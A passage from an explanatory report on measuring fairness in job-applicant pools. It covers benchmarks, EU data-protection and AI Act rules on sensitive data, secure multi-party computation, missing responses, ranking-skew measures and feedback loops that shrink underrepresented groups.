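Benchmarks drawn from workers or applicants count only people who have already got past some of the barriers that measuring input fairness is supposed to reveal. A woman who left technology after unfair treatment may no longer count as part of the technical workforce. JS, the invented job seeker without a catering degree, is missing from the applicant pool, but if the benchmark counts only people with the degree, it excludes her too, so the ratio does not reflect her absence.

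Fabris and colleagues describe job segregation as present conditions shaping the hiring decisions that create future ones. A benchmark based on the current workforce can also perpetuate segregation. If women hold 24% of technical jobs and make up 24% of an employer's applicants, the employer's representation ratio is 1. If it then selects men and women at equal rates, 24% of its hires will be women. If every employer did this, they could all pass the check every year while women's share of technical jobs stayed at 24%.

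The US regulations started from the premise that, without discrimination, an employer's workforce will in time come to resemble the labour pool from which it recruits. That premise helps to identify an employer that compares badly with its labour pool, but it does not account for discrimination that shaped the pool itself. Hazelwood has the same gap. The Court asked how far the city's policy had raised the 15.4% figure, but not how far past discrimination by suburban districts had lowered the 5.7% figure, which also included Hazelwood's own almost entirely white staff.

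One response is to use the general population as the benchmark, since few barriers to employment can distort it. But this holds each employer responsible for all earlier barriers, including those in schools. A hospital cannot recruit surgeons from among people who never went to medical school, and if it fails the check every time, its managers will learn to ignore the result.

It seems better to use several benchmarks and examine the gaps between them. Suppose that, for the job on the InfoJobs dashboard, women were 42% of qualified people within commuting range and 50% of the working-age population. Then

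39.39/50 = (39.39/35.09) × (35.09/42) × (42/50), or 0.79 = 1.12 × 0.84 × 0.84.

The factor of 1.12 compares this offer with similar ones, and suggests that the employer is doing slightly better than its competitors. The 0.84 in the middle compares applicants for such jobs with the people qualified to do them. A shortfall there points to a cause shared across employers, such as the usual wording of adverts or the way the platform distributes them. The last 0.84 compares qualified people with the population, and reflects education and careers over many years. An employer that checked only against similar jobs would miss both shortfalls.

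The qualified labour force is the most defensible of the four benchmarks for judging what an employer could do about its own pool, provided that "qualified" means able to do the job and not merely holding the usual credentials. The US rules made this benchmark less dependent on the status quo by counting areas where the employer could reasonably recruit as well as those where it already did, and by counting staff whom it could train. They also allowed data from colleges and training institutions, which can capture newly qualified people before the labour market has sorted them into jobs. The benchmark will still tend to be too low for groups with a long history of exclusion, since it leaves out people who avoided the training because they expected unfair treatment.

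### Overlapping groups and misleading averages

Checking one trait at a time can miss a shortfall in an intersectional group, which is defined by two or more traits. Suppose a pool of 100 should have 50 women and 40 older people, including 20 older women. It has 45 younger women, 5 older women, 15 younger men and 35 older men. Women make up 50% of the pool and older people 40%, so both ratios are 1. But the ratio for older women is 0.25, with a z-score of −3.75.

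The benchmark for a group such as older women has to come from data on the combination. Multiplying the separate shares of women and older people works only if the two traits are unrelated in the comparison population, and in segregated occupations they often aren't. Broad categories can also hide underrepresentation. The InfoJobs dashboard divides candidates into under 27, 27 to 37 and over 37, based on the ages of the platform's own users. This puts a 38-year-old and a 60-year-old in the same group, so a surplus of people around 40 could hide a shortage of people near retirement. The US rules let contractors treat minorities as a single group unless there was a substantial disparity for a particular minority group.

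Finer categories mean smaller numbers in each, so it helps to combine job offers. The InfoJobs data that He and colleagues used covered 558 job titles with an average of nearly 3,200 applications each, enough to detect quite small shortfalls. But the average candidate made about 2.6 applications, and applications from the same person for similar jobs are not independent evidence, so a pooled test should count people rather than applications.

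A group's share of applicants is commonly averaged across offers in one of two ways. A micro-average weights each offer by its number of applicants, while a macro-average gives every offer the same weight. If a company has one offer with 400 applicants, 45% of them women, and two offers with 20 applicants each, 15% of them women, the micro-average is 42% and the macro-average is 25%. Against a benchmark of 40%, women appear seriously underrepresented on the macro-average but not on the micro-average.

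He and colleagues recommend reporting both averages, so that a large neutral unit cannot hide disadvantage in several small ones. This helps in the example above, but not when gaps in opposite directions cancel out. If two jobs each have 100 applicants and a benchmark of 50% women, but one attracts 70% women and the other 30%, both averages are 50%. The dashboard's histograms are more useful here than either average because they show how a metric varies across offers. When benchmarks differ between jobs, an employer should also add up the expected number of women for each job and compare the total with the actual number. Otherwise a change in the mix of jobs can look like a change in who applies.

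Testing thousands of offers separately also produces false alarms. Even if every pool on InfoJobs were a random draw from its benchmark, we would expect about 210 of the 8,429 offers (2.5%) to have a z below −1.96 for women. Testing six combinations of sex and age would multiply the false alarms. Requiring both a low ratio and a low z would remove the trivial gaps in large pools, but not the false alarms in small ones. He and colleagues treat thresholds as prompts to investigate, and found suitable ones too hard to set for the system to be used for automatic alerts straight away.

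### Finding where the group drops out

The dashboard also tracks how a pool changes while an offer is open, which He and colleagues suggest could help recruiters see whether rewording an advert or showing it to new audiences has worked. The cumulative share is a poor guide to this. If 20 of the first 100 applicants are women, and 20 of the next 50 are women after a change in wording, women's share of new applicants has doubled from 20% to 40%, but their share of the whole pool has risen only to 27%. Recruiters should compare people who applied before the change with those who applied after it, and decide in advance when to do so, because anyone who checks every day will eventually see a large gap by chance.

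A final pool cannot show where a group was lost, but counts at each step can. The following invented figures lead to the pool of 120 applicants with 20 women:

| Step | Men | Women | Women's share | Women's rate of reaching this step, relative to men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified and within commuting range | 6,000 | 4,000 | 40% | |
| Saw the advert | 3,000 | 1,800 | 37.5% | 0.90 |
| Started an application | 200 | 108 | 35% | 0.90 |
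| Completed the application | 100 | 20 | 17% | 0.37 |

Multiplying the figures in the last column gives 0.30, women's overall rate of applying relative to men's. Most of the gap arises because women were less likely to finish the form. Half of the men who started it finished, but fewer than a fifth of the women did. The employer should examine the form before paying for more adverts.

Each step is calculated in the same way as the impact ratio, but the calculation starts before anyone has applied. Only the first row needs an outside benchmark, because each later step is compared with the people who reached the previous one. An employer that cannot agree on a benchmark can still find a faulty application form, but would miss a skew that arose earlier, just as the impact ratio misses a skewed pool.

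Collecting these counts requires cooperation, because the platform has records of who saw the advert, while perhaps only the employer or its software vendor has records of who started the form. People who give up before the questions about sex or ethnicity leave no answers, so the step that loses the most people may also be the hardest to measure.

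## How can employers learn who applied without misusing sensitive data?

An employer can calculate pool diversity only if it knows which group each applicant belongs to. CVs rarely state this, some applicants would rather not say, and EU data protection law mostly bars employers from recording the most sensitive traits, such as ethnicity and disability. Collecting the data also creates a risk, because a prejudiced manager could use it against applicants.

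There is little published evidence from inside firms about why they lack such data. At InfoJobs, developers, product managers and in-house lawyers discussed the obstacles among themselves before designing a monitoring system with He and colleagues. Their main obstacle was the law. They also worried that intrusive questions would damage the company's reputation, and that distrustful candidates would skip them, making the data sparse and skewed. This is the view of one company that already wanted to monitor fairness. Other employers may lack the data for a simpler reason, since many of those the ICO spoke to had no bias monitoring at all.

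### Why consent rarely works in hiring

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all personal data, but Article 9 also bans processing "special categories", including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. These categories only partly match the traits that discrimination law protects. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), age and gender are not special categories, while trade union membership and political opinions are, although the EU's non-discrimination directives do not protect them. An employer can therefore count women or older applicants under the GDPR's ordinary rules, which still require it to collect no more data than it needs. Counting disabled or minority ethnic applicants is much harder because health and ethnicity are special categories.

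The obvious exception is explicit consent, but consent must be freely given. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, considers this unlikely when one side has much more power than the other. An applicant who wants the job may suspect that a blank answer will count against her, so she has no real choice. He and colleagues conclude that a hiring company generally cannot rely on applicants' consent to process special categories of data for fairness monitoring.

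### The AI Act's exception for detecting bias

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes hiring software as high-risk. Its original Article 10(5) let providers, usually the companies that develop such systems, process special categories of personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *It's complicated* (2025), a legal analysis, treats this as a right the Act grants providers alongside the burdens it imposes on them. He and colleagues read the right as covering only the data for training, validating and testing a system, not monitoring after launch. It also excluded deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use a system, such as employers.

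In late 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to deployers, and the extension became law in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaces Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a. The first paragraph keeps the old exception for providers of high-risk systems. The second lets deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems, process special categories of personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct biases that could, for example, lead to unlawful discrimination. The Commission had proposed a looser test for the extension. According to Matheson's *EDPB EDPS publishes opinion on AI Digital Omnibus proposal*, a law firm's summary, the EDPB and the EU institutions' data protection supervisor asked legislators to restore "strictly necessary", and the final text does so.

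The amendment clearly lets more parties use the exception. It may also let them use it at more stages, because the paragraph on deployers does not mention training data. He and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the proposal still excluded monitoring after launch, but an employer could argue that the wording that became law allows it.

The exception applies less clearly to input fairness. If an advert-delivery algorithm or an automated form kept a group away, an employer can plausibly argue that it is looking for bias linked to an AI system. That argument is much weaker if the cause was recruiting through staff referrals. An employer that uses no AI is also neither a provider nor a deployer. The amendment states that the new paragraph creates no duty to look for bias, so an employer can lawfully ignore it. The main duties for high-risk hiring systems begin only on 2 December 2027.

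Anyone who uses the exception must meet six conditions. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice; limit re-use of the sensitive data and apply state-of-the-art privacy protection; control and document access; keep the data from other parties; delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends; and record why the processing was strictly necessary. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the same conditions, under their old numbering, into a checklist. Its questions include whether access logs would reveal unauthorised viewing and whether the company has shown, for instance through a statistical analysis, that it could not reliably detect bias without the sensitive data.

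*On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) discusses a company that collects data on ethnic origin to correct bias in recruitment. If the company meets all the conditions, it is probably compliant, but if it then uses the same data for anything else, it breaks both the AI Act and the GDPR. The deletion rule also stops an employer from keeping applicants' ethnicity on file to compare pools from year to year, so the employer would have to store the totals instead.

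The legal position may shift again. The EDPB and the Commission have been preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together. *A view from Brussels* (2026), from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported that the guidelines would cover bias detection and might be final by the end of 2026. Even if employers had a settled legal basis for asking, applicants could still refuse to answer.

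### Splitting the answer between two organisations

He and colleagues use secure multi-party computation so that the employer never sees the answers. These methods let several organisations calculate a result from their combined data without showing the data to each other. A trusted third party, such as a research centre or a non-profit organisation, collects the answers, so applicants give their consent to that party and not to the employer.

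Suppose an applicant called Ana belongs to an ethnic minority that has the code 1, while everyone else has the code 0.

1. Ana submits her application, and the platform redirects her to a page run by the third party. It passes on a pseudonymous identifier so that the two organisations can match their records later.
2. The page asks for her ethnicity, and she can decline. She answers, so her value *G* is 1. If she had declined, the third party would have recorded a dummy value of −1.
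3. The third party draws a random number *R*, say 7,316, and splits her value into two shares. The employer receives *G* + *R* = 7,317, and the third party keeps −*R* = −7,316. It then deletes the original answer.
4. When a monitoring report is due, the two organisations run a joint computation on their shares. Ana's shares add up to 1, but the software never shows that sum to either side. It checks, still in split form, whether each hidden value equals 1, and leaves out the dummy values.
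5. The software adds up the matches for the whole pool and releases only group-level figures, such as the minority's share of applicants.

The employer learns nothing from Ana's share. It would receive 7,317 if she belonged to the minority and *R* was 7,316, if she did not and *R* was 7,317, or if she declined and *R* was 7,318. Software of this kind normally draws *R* from a huge range and wraps around at the end, so even an unusually large or small share gives no hint. Because people who decline also get a share, the employer cannot see who answered.

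Adding up hidden values is simple. Suppose three applicants have the hidden values 1, 0 and 1. The employer holds 52, 18 and 95, and the third party holds −51, −18 and −94. Each adds up its own numbers, giving 165 and −163. Together, these sums give 2, the correct count, without revealing which two applicants it includes. Checking whether a hidden value equals a particular code takes more work because the two computers have to exchange masked messages, but standard software can do it.

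The privacy guarantee assumes that the employer and the third party do not collude and that both follow the protocol, even if they are curious about the data. If they pooled their shares, they could recover every answer. Collusion seems more likely if the third party depends on the employer for business. He et al. leave open who should qualify as the third party and who should supervise it.

Applicants also have to trust the third party more than the term "secure computation" suggests, because it sees each answer before splitting it. Ana's browser could instead split her answer and send one share to each organisation, so that neither held the whole answer. She would still have to trust whoever wrote the page's software.

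The released totals can also reveal an individual's data. If a dashboard shows 20 ethnic minority applicants on Monday and 21 on Tuesday, and only Ana applied in between, the employer knows that she belongs to an ethnic minority. The protocol does not prevent this, because secure computation hides the inputs but not what someone can work out from the results. A minimum pool size helps only a little, because the employer could still compare a pool of 100 people with the same pool minus one. The third party would need to control which totals it helps to calculate, and how often.

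The timing of the third party's request also matters. In He and colleagues' protocol, the platform redirects applicants to the third party straight after they apply, but their legal argument relies on seeking consent only after applicants know the result, when refusing can no longer hurt their chances. Asking later makes consent more convincing, but the employer then cannot use the figures to fix an advert while the job is still open. Rejected applicants may also be less willing to share their data, or more willing if they suspect discrimination. He and colleagues say we do not yet know how the result affects willingness to share.

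### What the tests covered

He and colleagues first checked that the hidden calculation gives the right answers. They generated synthetic pools of 10 to 10,000 candidates, 43% of them women and 13% elderly on average, and built in penalties that lowered both groups' scores and chances of acceptance. They calculated the fairness measures both openly and with the protocol, in five trials for each setting. The average difference between the two results was about 10⁻⁹, which comes from rounding in the secure arithmetic.

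InfoJobs then ran a version on production data from January to June 2024. It processed 1,778,532 applications from 687,638 candidates for 8,429 job offers in about 46 minutes, on a cluster of up to 12 machines. That is fast enough for InfoJobs to run such checks regularly. A data scientist built the system in about five months with help from colleagues, and most of the work went into combining databases and designing the dashboard.

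The data were real, but nobody had donated them to a third party for monitoring. The system used only age and gender, which are not special categories of data and which candidates may give the platform in ordinary use. InfoJobs also acted as the third party itself, keeping the two sets of shares in separate encrypted datasets. It already had the ages and genders, so the protocol did not hide them from anyone. He and colleagues chose these traits because special categories would have required new data collection and more legal work, and probably a small pilot instead of a production run.

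The trial therefore shows that the calculation works at scale, but it did not test whether applicants would follow the link, trust the organisation behind it and reveal their ethnicity. It also did not test two independent organisations exchanging messages over a network, which could take longer. The Boston Women's Workforce Council provides a precedent for computing across organisations, as it uses secure computation to measure gender and racial pay gaps from data that the contributing parties keep private.

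### When applicants do not answer

In *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026) surveyed 833 job seekers in European countries where the GDPR and the AI Act apply. To learn what would persuade them to take part in monitoring, the survey had each participant choose five times between two hypothetical schemes, with the option of rejecting both. The schemes differed in seven ways, including who stored the data and whether donors received a gift card.

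When participants ranked these features directly, they put privacy first, such as what information the scheme collected and how it protected the data. But their choices between schemes depended more on the fairness goal and the payment. They preferred splitting the data between organisations to anonymisation alone, and trusted research centres more than commercial companies. Surprisingly, they were more willing to take part when a scheme asked for more data. He and colleagues suspect that participants thought extra data would do more for fairness. Input fairness requires only demographic data, the smallest request in the survey, so a scheme that asks for nothing else might be less attractive.

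People who had agreed to take a survey made these choices about hypothetical schemes. The choices show which design to try first, but not how many real applicants would answer or whether some groups would answer less often than others.

Low response rates can matter far more than any error in the secure computation, which is accurate to about a billionth. Suppose 100 people apply and 60 state their sex, of whom 15 are women. Women are 25% of those who answered. Their share of all applicants could be as low as 15%, if everyone who did not answer is a man, or as high as 55%, if everyone who did not answer is a woman.

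A report on the pool must therefore state its denominator. Dividing by all candidates, as He and colleagues do for pool diversity, gives 15% here and in effect assumes that nobody who declined to answer is a woman. Dividing by the people who answered gives 25%. Against a benchmark of 25%, the representation ratio is 0.6 with the first denominator and 1 with the second, so the employer could report a serious shortfall or none from the same answers. For the InfoJobs offer with 39.39% women, if a tenth of applicants had left the question blank, women's true share could be as high as 49% if the reported figure was a share of all applicants, or as low as 35% if it was a share of those who answered.

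How far an employer can narrow the range depends on why people did not answer. Statisticians distinguish three situations. If answers are missing completely at random, those who answered are like everyone else, and 25% is a fair estimate. This situation is nearly impossible in practice, according to He and colleagues. If answers are, in the confusing term, missing at random, the chance of answering depends only on things the employer can see, such as education. If answers are missing not at random, the chance of answering depends on the trait itself, for example because members of a minority fear that the answer will hurt them.

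Reweighting can correct for differences that the employer can see. Suppose half of the 100 applicants are graduates:

| | Applicants | Answered | Women among those who answered | Women's share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 50 | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| Non-graduates | 50 | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| All | 100 | 60 | 15 | 25% |

Graduates were twice as likely to answer, so they count for too much in the 25%. Graduates and non-graduates each make up half of the pool, and weighting them equally gives 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 45% = 30%. This is correct only if women and men with the same education were equally likely to answer.

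Imputation fills in the missing answers with predictions and depends on the same assumption. If we predict a 15% chance that each of the 10 silent graduates is a woman, and a 45% chance for each of the 30 silent non-graduates, we add 1.5 + 13.5 = 15 women, which again gives 30%. We need to add up the probabilities because a program that assigned each person to the more likely sex would classify all 40 as men and report 15%. Prediction also creates a privacy risk, because a model that guesses sensitive traits well can leak them. He et al. suggest making the predictions only inside the secure computation.

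Neither method helps if being a woman itself makes someone less likely to answer. If women were half as likely to answer as men, the 15 women and 45 men who answered would come from a pool of 40 women and 60 men. Women would then be 40% of the pool but only 25% of those who answered. Employers cannot tell from the answers alone whether this happened.

The bounds are wide because they assume nothing about the applicants who didn't answer. An employer can narrow them by stating an assumption that others can dispute. If women are at least half as likely as men to answer, but no more likely, their share is between 25% and 40%. A higher response rate also narrows the bounds. If 92 of the 100 applicants had answered, 23 of them women, the share would be between 23% and 31%, which is below a benchmark of 40% however the other eight would have answered. Employers would do better to spend money on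 raising the response rate than on more elaborate corrections, and should publish the bounds with any corrected estimate.

### Other ways to count

The protocol is one of several options, and some of them can work together.

| Method | Who learns an individual's group | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-identification form with the application | The employer, unless it keeps the answers separate | Blank answers, and doubtful consent for special categories |
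| Third party with secure computation | The third party, briefly | Blank answers, and nobody has tested the collection step in hiring |
| Inference from names | Whoever runs the software, as a guess | Errors that can hide a shortfall |
| Differential privacy | Depends on how the answers are collected | Too much noise for small groups |
| Survey by a public body | The public body | Too few respondents for any one employer |

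A self-identification form is the cheapest option and may be enough for age and sex. For ethnicity or disability, an EU employer could try to rely on the AI Act's new exception, but it would have to show that its own access to the answers was strictly necessary. That will be harder to show if secure computation becomes easy to buy. The exception also forbids passing the data to other parties, so the employer could not simply give the answers to an outside auditor.

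Inferring ethnicity from names avoids blank answers but introduces errors. Suppose 60 of 1,000 applicants belong to a minority, against a benchmark of 10%, so the representation ratio is 0.6. Software recognises 80% of the minority's names and wrongly assigns 5% of the other names to the minority. It counts 48 + 47 = 95 minority applicants, which raises the ratio to 0.95 and hides most of the shortfall. An analyst who knows both error rates can correct the total, but measuring them requires a sample of people who have stated their ethnicity, and the rates may differ between countries and generations. Employers can also infer almost nothing about disability from names. Applicants have no say in whether their ethnicity is guessed, and recording the guess may raise the same problem under Article 9 as recording their answer.

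Researchers have also built tools that look for bias without demographic data, such as the one in the Dutch audit. These tools search for clusters of similar people whom an algorithm treats differently from the rest. They could help with output and outcome fairness, but they are poorly suited to finding groups that rarely or never applied, since there are few or no records to cluster.

Published totals can reveal information about individuals. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise to the totals, so that one person's data barely changes them. A parameter called ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and lower values mean more noise and stronger protection. For a simple count, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε, which is about 3 people at ε = 0.5 and 28 at ε = 0.05. In an average InfoJobs pool of 211, noise of 3 hardly matters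 for a group with 84 expected applicants, but it could hide the absence of half of a group with 6. He and colleagues cite research by Zaccour and others, who found fairness measures reliable at ε of about 0.5 with 1,000 people, and at 0.05 only with more than 5,000. Updating the dashboard every day also weakens the protection, because someone could average out the fresh noise over many releases. It seems best to use secure computation to protect applicants' answers and add a little noise to occasional totals for large groups of job offers.

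A public body could instead ask a random sample of the workforce which jobs they had applied for. People have less reason to fear that a statistics office will affect their chances of being hired, and the survey could include those who saw a vacancy but gave up before applying, who do not appear in applicant records. It could show whether disabled people apply less often for a whole occupation and supply the benchmark for that occupation. But a survey of one in every 400 workers would include, on average, about 0.5 people from a pool of 211 applicants, so it could not show a particular employer that its own form is turning disabled people away.

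## If applicants are treated alike, does a skewed pool still matter?

If an employer expects 45% of its applicants to be women but only 31% are, treating everyone alike from then on carries the shortfall into every later stage. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, analysed records from eight US technology companies, where the average job posting attracted 233 applicants. About 36 of them passed screening, 7 passed the first interview and 2 received offers. If 31% of those applicants are women, and men and women pass each stage at equal rates, about 72 women apply, 11 pass screening, 2 pass the first interview and an average of 0.6 receive an offer. The chance that both offers go to men is about 48%, compared with about 30% if women make up 45% of the pool.

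### Ranking measures that take the pool as their standard

Skew@k, a common measure for software that ranks applicants, compares a group's share of the top *k* places with a standard. The version introduced earlier, which He and colleagues use, subtracts the group's share of the pool from its share of those places.

Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, define it as a logarithm in their work for LinkedIn:

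Skew@k = ln(share of the top *k* / desired share).

Both versions are zero when the group has exactly the standard share and negative when it has less. The logarithm gives doubling and halving the same size, +0.69 and −0.69. In the LinkedIn paper's example, 32,000 men and 48,000 women meet a recruiter's requirements, but men hold only 20 of the top 100 places. Their share is 0.2 against a desired 0.4, so the skew is ln 0.5, or −0.69. (The paper prints −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm.)

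The difference version has the pool built in as the standard, while the logarithmic version leaves the desired share open. Geyik and colleagues mention a comparison population, a legal requirement or a voluntary commitment as possible sources. For the pool of ten men and two women and a shortlist of six, the choice of standard decides the verdict:

| Women on the shortlist | Difference from the pool share (16.7%) | Log ratio to the pool share | Difference from a 40% benchmark | Log ratio to the benchmark |
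|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −23 points | −0.88 |
| 2 | +17 points | +0.69 | −7 points | −0.18 |

A shortlist with both women overrepresents them by the first standard and underrepresents them by the second.

He and colleagues recommend Skew@k when only a place on the shortlist matters. When the order matters too, they suggest a measure that gives higher places more weight, then subtracts the total weight of everyone else's places from the total for the group's. If the software ranked the two women third and ninth, the result for the top six is 0.5 − 2.8 = −2.3. This measure does not compare the shortlist with the pool, but it is no better than Skew@k at detecting a skewed pool, because it is negative for almost any small group, even one that is small for reasons that are not unfair.

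### Re-ranking towards a target

Geyik and colleagues turned the desired share into a rule for building the list. A group with desired share *p* must hold at least *p* × *k* of the top *k* places, rounded down, and at most *p* × *k*, rounded up. Their greedy algorithm, which LinkedIn adopted, fills the list from the top. At each place, if any groups are about to fall below their minimum, it picks the highest-scoring candidate left in those groups. Otherwise it picks the highest-scoring candidate left in any group that has not reached its maximum.

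If the target is the pool share of one-sixth, a shortlist of six must include one woman. The software had already ranked a woman third, so the algorithm changes nothing. If the women had ranked ninth and twelfth, the algorithm would have moved the first of them up to sixth.

A target of 40% has more effect:

| Place | Fewest women allowed so far | Most women allowed so far | Algorithm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
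| 1 | 0 | 1 | Man ranked 1st |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Man ranked 2nd |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Woman ranked 3rd |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | Man ranked 4th |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | Woman ranked 9th |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | Man ranked 5th |

Both women must be on the list by fifth place, and would have to be even if the software had ranked them last. The man it ranked sixth loses his place to the woman it ranked ninth. Since 40% of six is 2.4, the rule would allow a third woman, and it would require one on a shortlist of eight, but the pool has only two. Geyik and colleagues assume that every group has enough candidates, and suggest falling back on another group if one runs out, which here means adding another man.

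The shortlist now includes every woman who applied and four of the ten men. The men's impact ratio is 0.4, so the employer fails the usual check for adverse impact, with men as the disadvantaged group.

Corrections made after people apply can therefore stop software from adding to a shortfall, and in a larger pool they can offset part of one. If 20 of 120 applicants are women, a shortlist of six can easily include three. But the employer must then shortlist 15% of the women and 3% of the men, and this gap widens as the pool becomes more skewed. These corrections also don't help women who were kept from applying by a bad form or a badly placed advert.

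Re-ranking can do more if it happens before anyone applies. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (Kaya and Bogers, 2025) describes how recruiters work at Jobindex, which runs Denmark's largest job portal. An algorithm compares a job advert with more than 160,000 CVs and suggests candidates to the recruiters, who contact the people they shortlist and encourage them to apply. A target share for the shortlist would change who enters the applicant pool, and a third woman would probably be available.

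LinkedIn's recruiter search also covers people who have not applied. In a three-week experiment in 2018, the company gave re-ranked results to a random half of hundreds of thousands of recruiters. The share of searches in which both genders met their minimum representation throughout the list rose from 33% to 95%. In the top 100, the average skew of the worse-represented gender went from −0.259 to −0.011, or roughly from 77% to 99% of its desired share. Recruiters sent about as many messages as before, and candidates accepted about as many. The published results do not show whether women received more of those messages.

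*An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, an outside audit by Behzad, Devic and colleagues, found that the top of the list was less balanced. They ran searches in spring 2025 and inferred candidates' gender from their first names. In nearly every search they analysed, women held less than their share of the top 25 places, and the gap faded by about the 100th place. Rounding explains some of this, since a group can't hold a fraction of a place, but a gap remained after the auditors subtracted the skew that no ranking could avoid. They used a cheaper version of the product that shows only people within three connections of the recruiter, and LinkedIn may have changed its method since 2019.

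LinkedIn and the auditors both judged a ranking by comparing its top results with everyone the search returned. If 10% of those people were women, a ranking with 10% women at the top would get a perfect score, even if the search criteria had excluded most of the women who could do the job.

### Does a balanced shortlist lead to balanced hires?

An employer with enough women in its pool could shortlist equal numbers of men and women and leave the final choice to a manager. Parasurama and Ipeirotis modelled this policy for a pool in which men outnumber women but the two groups are equally able. An algorithm scores everyone and shortlists the highest-scoring men and women in equal numbers. A manager without gender bias then scores the shortlisted candidates and hires the best, whatever their gender. The result depends mainly on θ, the correlation between the algorithm's scores and the manager's.

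Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply for two jobs, and an algorithm shortlists 20 of them. Without the constraint, we would expect 14 men and 6 women on the shortlist. The constraint replaces the four lowest-scoring men with the next four women, which makes 10 of each. If the manager's scores match the algorithm's exactly (θ = 1), she hires the two people the algorithm scored highest, who would have been on either shortlist. The four added women have no chance, and women still get 30% of the jobs on average. If her scores are unrelated to the algorithm's (θ = 0), each of the 20 candidates is equally likely to be hired, so women get half of the jobs on average. Between these extremes, the more the manager agrees with the algorithm, the less the constraint raises women's share of the jobs.

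To estimate θ, Parasurama and Ipeirotis used 799,108 applications for 3,608 jobs. The companies' records showed only who had passed each stage, so the researchers trained one model to predict the screeners' decisions from CVs and job descriptions, and another to predict who would pass the first interview. The average correlation between the two models' scores was 0.43.

The policy was simulated on postings kept out of the training data, for jobs where women were a minority of applicants. Women made up 31% of the pool, 50% of the shortlist by design, and 41% of those who passed the first interview. The constraint closed about half the gap to parity. In engineering and technical jobs, women went from 23% of the pool to 36% of those who passed.

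The correlation does not explain all the differences between jobs. Finance and accounting had the highest average correlation, 0.49, and the share of women there rose from 35% to 45%. Engineering had a similar correlation, 0.45, but ended much further from parity, probably because its pool was more skewed. A regression across 254 postings supports this explanation, since each extra percentage point of women in the pool went with about one more point among the finalists, even with equal shortlists. When men outnumber women by more, the algorithm must go further down its ranking of women to fill half the shortlist, and a manager who partly agrees with that ranking will reject more of the women it adds.

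These results come from simulations, so no company has shown that its hires would change this way. Both models learned from the same CVs, but a manager also learns things in an interview that aren't in a CV. The real correlation may therefore be lower than 0.43, which would make the constraint more effective. But the results depend on managers not reacting to the policy, and some might mark down candidates they suspect were included to balance the numbers.

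Managers can also undermine a policy if they have no incentive to support it. *Hiring with Algorithmic Fairness Constraints*, an earlier draft by Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2023), recounts press reports that Facebook gave recruiters one point for each hire and a second point if the hire added to diversity. The engineers and managers who made the final decisions had no such incentive and turned down many candidates who would have added to diversity, and many recruiters went back to their old methods.

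Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose an algorithm that still shortlists equal numbers of men and women, but favours candidates for whom it predicts similar scores from the manager. In the simulations this produced the highest share of women among hires, with little loss of quality. Using the pool as a standard can limit a group's share as well as protect it. Matching the shortlist to the pool's gender mix lowered women's share compared with no constraint, because women in these companies had passed screening at higher rates than men.

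### How a small group can shrink further

So far we have assumed a fixed applicant pool, but how employers and platforms treat people affects who applies next time. As noted earlier, poor service can drive a group off a job platform, which leaves the platform with less data about that group and makes its service to them even worse.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, gave an early formal account of this feedback loop. In their model, a group's size in the next round is

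users now × share who stay + newcomers,

and the share who stay falls as the system's errors for that group rise. Suppose each group gains 1,000 newcomers per round and loses users in proportion to its error rate. Its size then settles at 1,000 divided by the error rate, which is 10,000 users at 10% errors and 5,000 at 20%. Two groups that arrive in equal numbers end up in a ratio of two to one.

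The gap can also open when a system starts out fair. In an example from Hashimoto and colleagues, a system must pick a single number for everyone, but half of the users want −1 and half want +1. Picking 0 minimises the average squared error and is equally bad for both groups. If one group grows by 1% while the other shrinks by 1%, the best number moves slightly towards what the larger group wants, so more of its members stay and fewer of the other group's do. With the retention rule in the example, the 1% deviation becomes about 1.1% in the next round and keeps growing. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that a fair starting point is unstable whenever making the system better for one group makes it sufficiently worse for the other. They also simulated a classifier that was equally accurate for two groups at first. On most runs, its accuracy for the group that had become smaller fell sharply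 after about 300 rounds of retraining.

To fix this, they trained the system to do well on the cases it handles worst, which kept accuracy at about 80% in that simulation. They also tested the method on text autocompletion, using 1,000 responses from online workers who typed tweets in African-American or standard American English. The estimated share of African-American English users who would keep using the system rose from 70% to 85%. But they called the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions, because the people it protects may not match the groups that have historically faced disadvantage. The same problem arises when the method is used in hiring.

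*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) showed that rules that seem fair in each round can make a group's share of participants shrink over time if they equalise something other than what makes people leave. Equalising selection rates, a familiar fairness rule, can have this effect in hiring if rejection discourages women more than men, as Brands and Fernandez-Mateo found among executives.

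The 2025 LinkedIn audit tested something close to the first step of the loop. When Behzad and colleagues repeated searches over five days, women dropped out of the top 25 and top 50 more often than men, by about 7 percentage points. Recruiters could then contact women less often, giving them less reason to keep their profiles up to date. The auditors could not tell whether people had disappeared because they had been hired or because the ranking had changed, and they did not study whether anyone left LinkedIn.

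Job platforms also differ from Hashimoto and colleagues' model, in which people who get good service stay. Someone who finds a job through a platform may stop using it for years, and people who need work may keep using one that serves them badly. A group may therefore shrink because its members found work or because they gave up. A proper test would have to follow the same job seekers over several years to distinguish the two.

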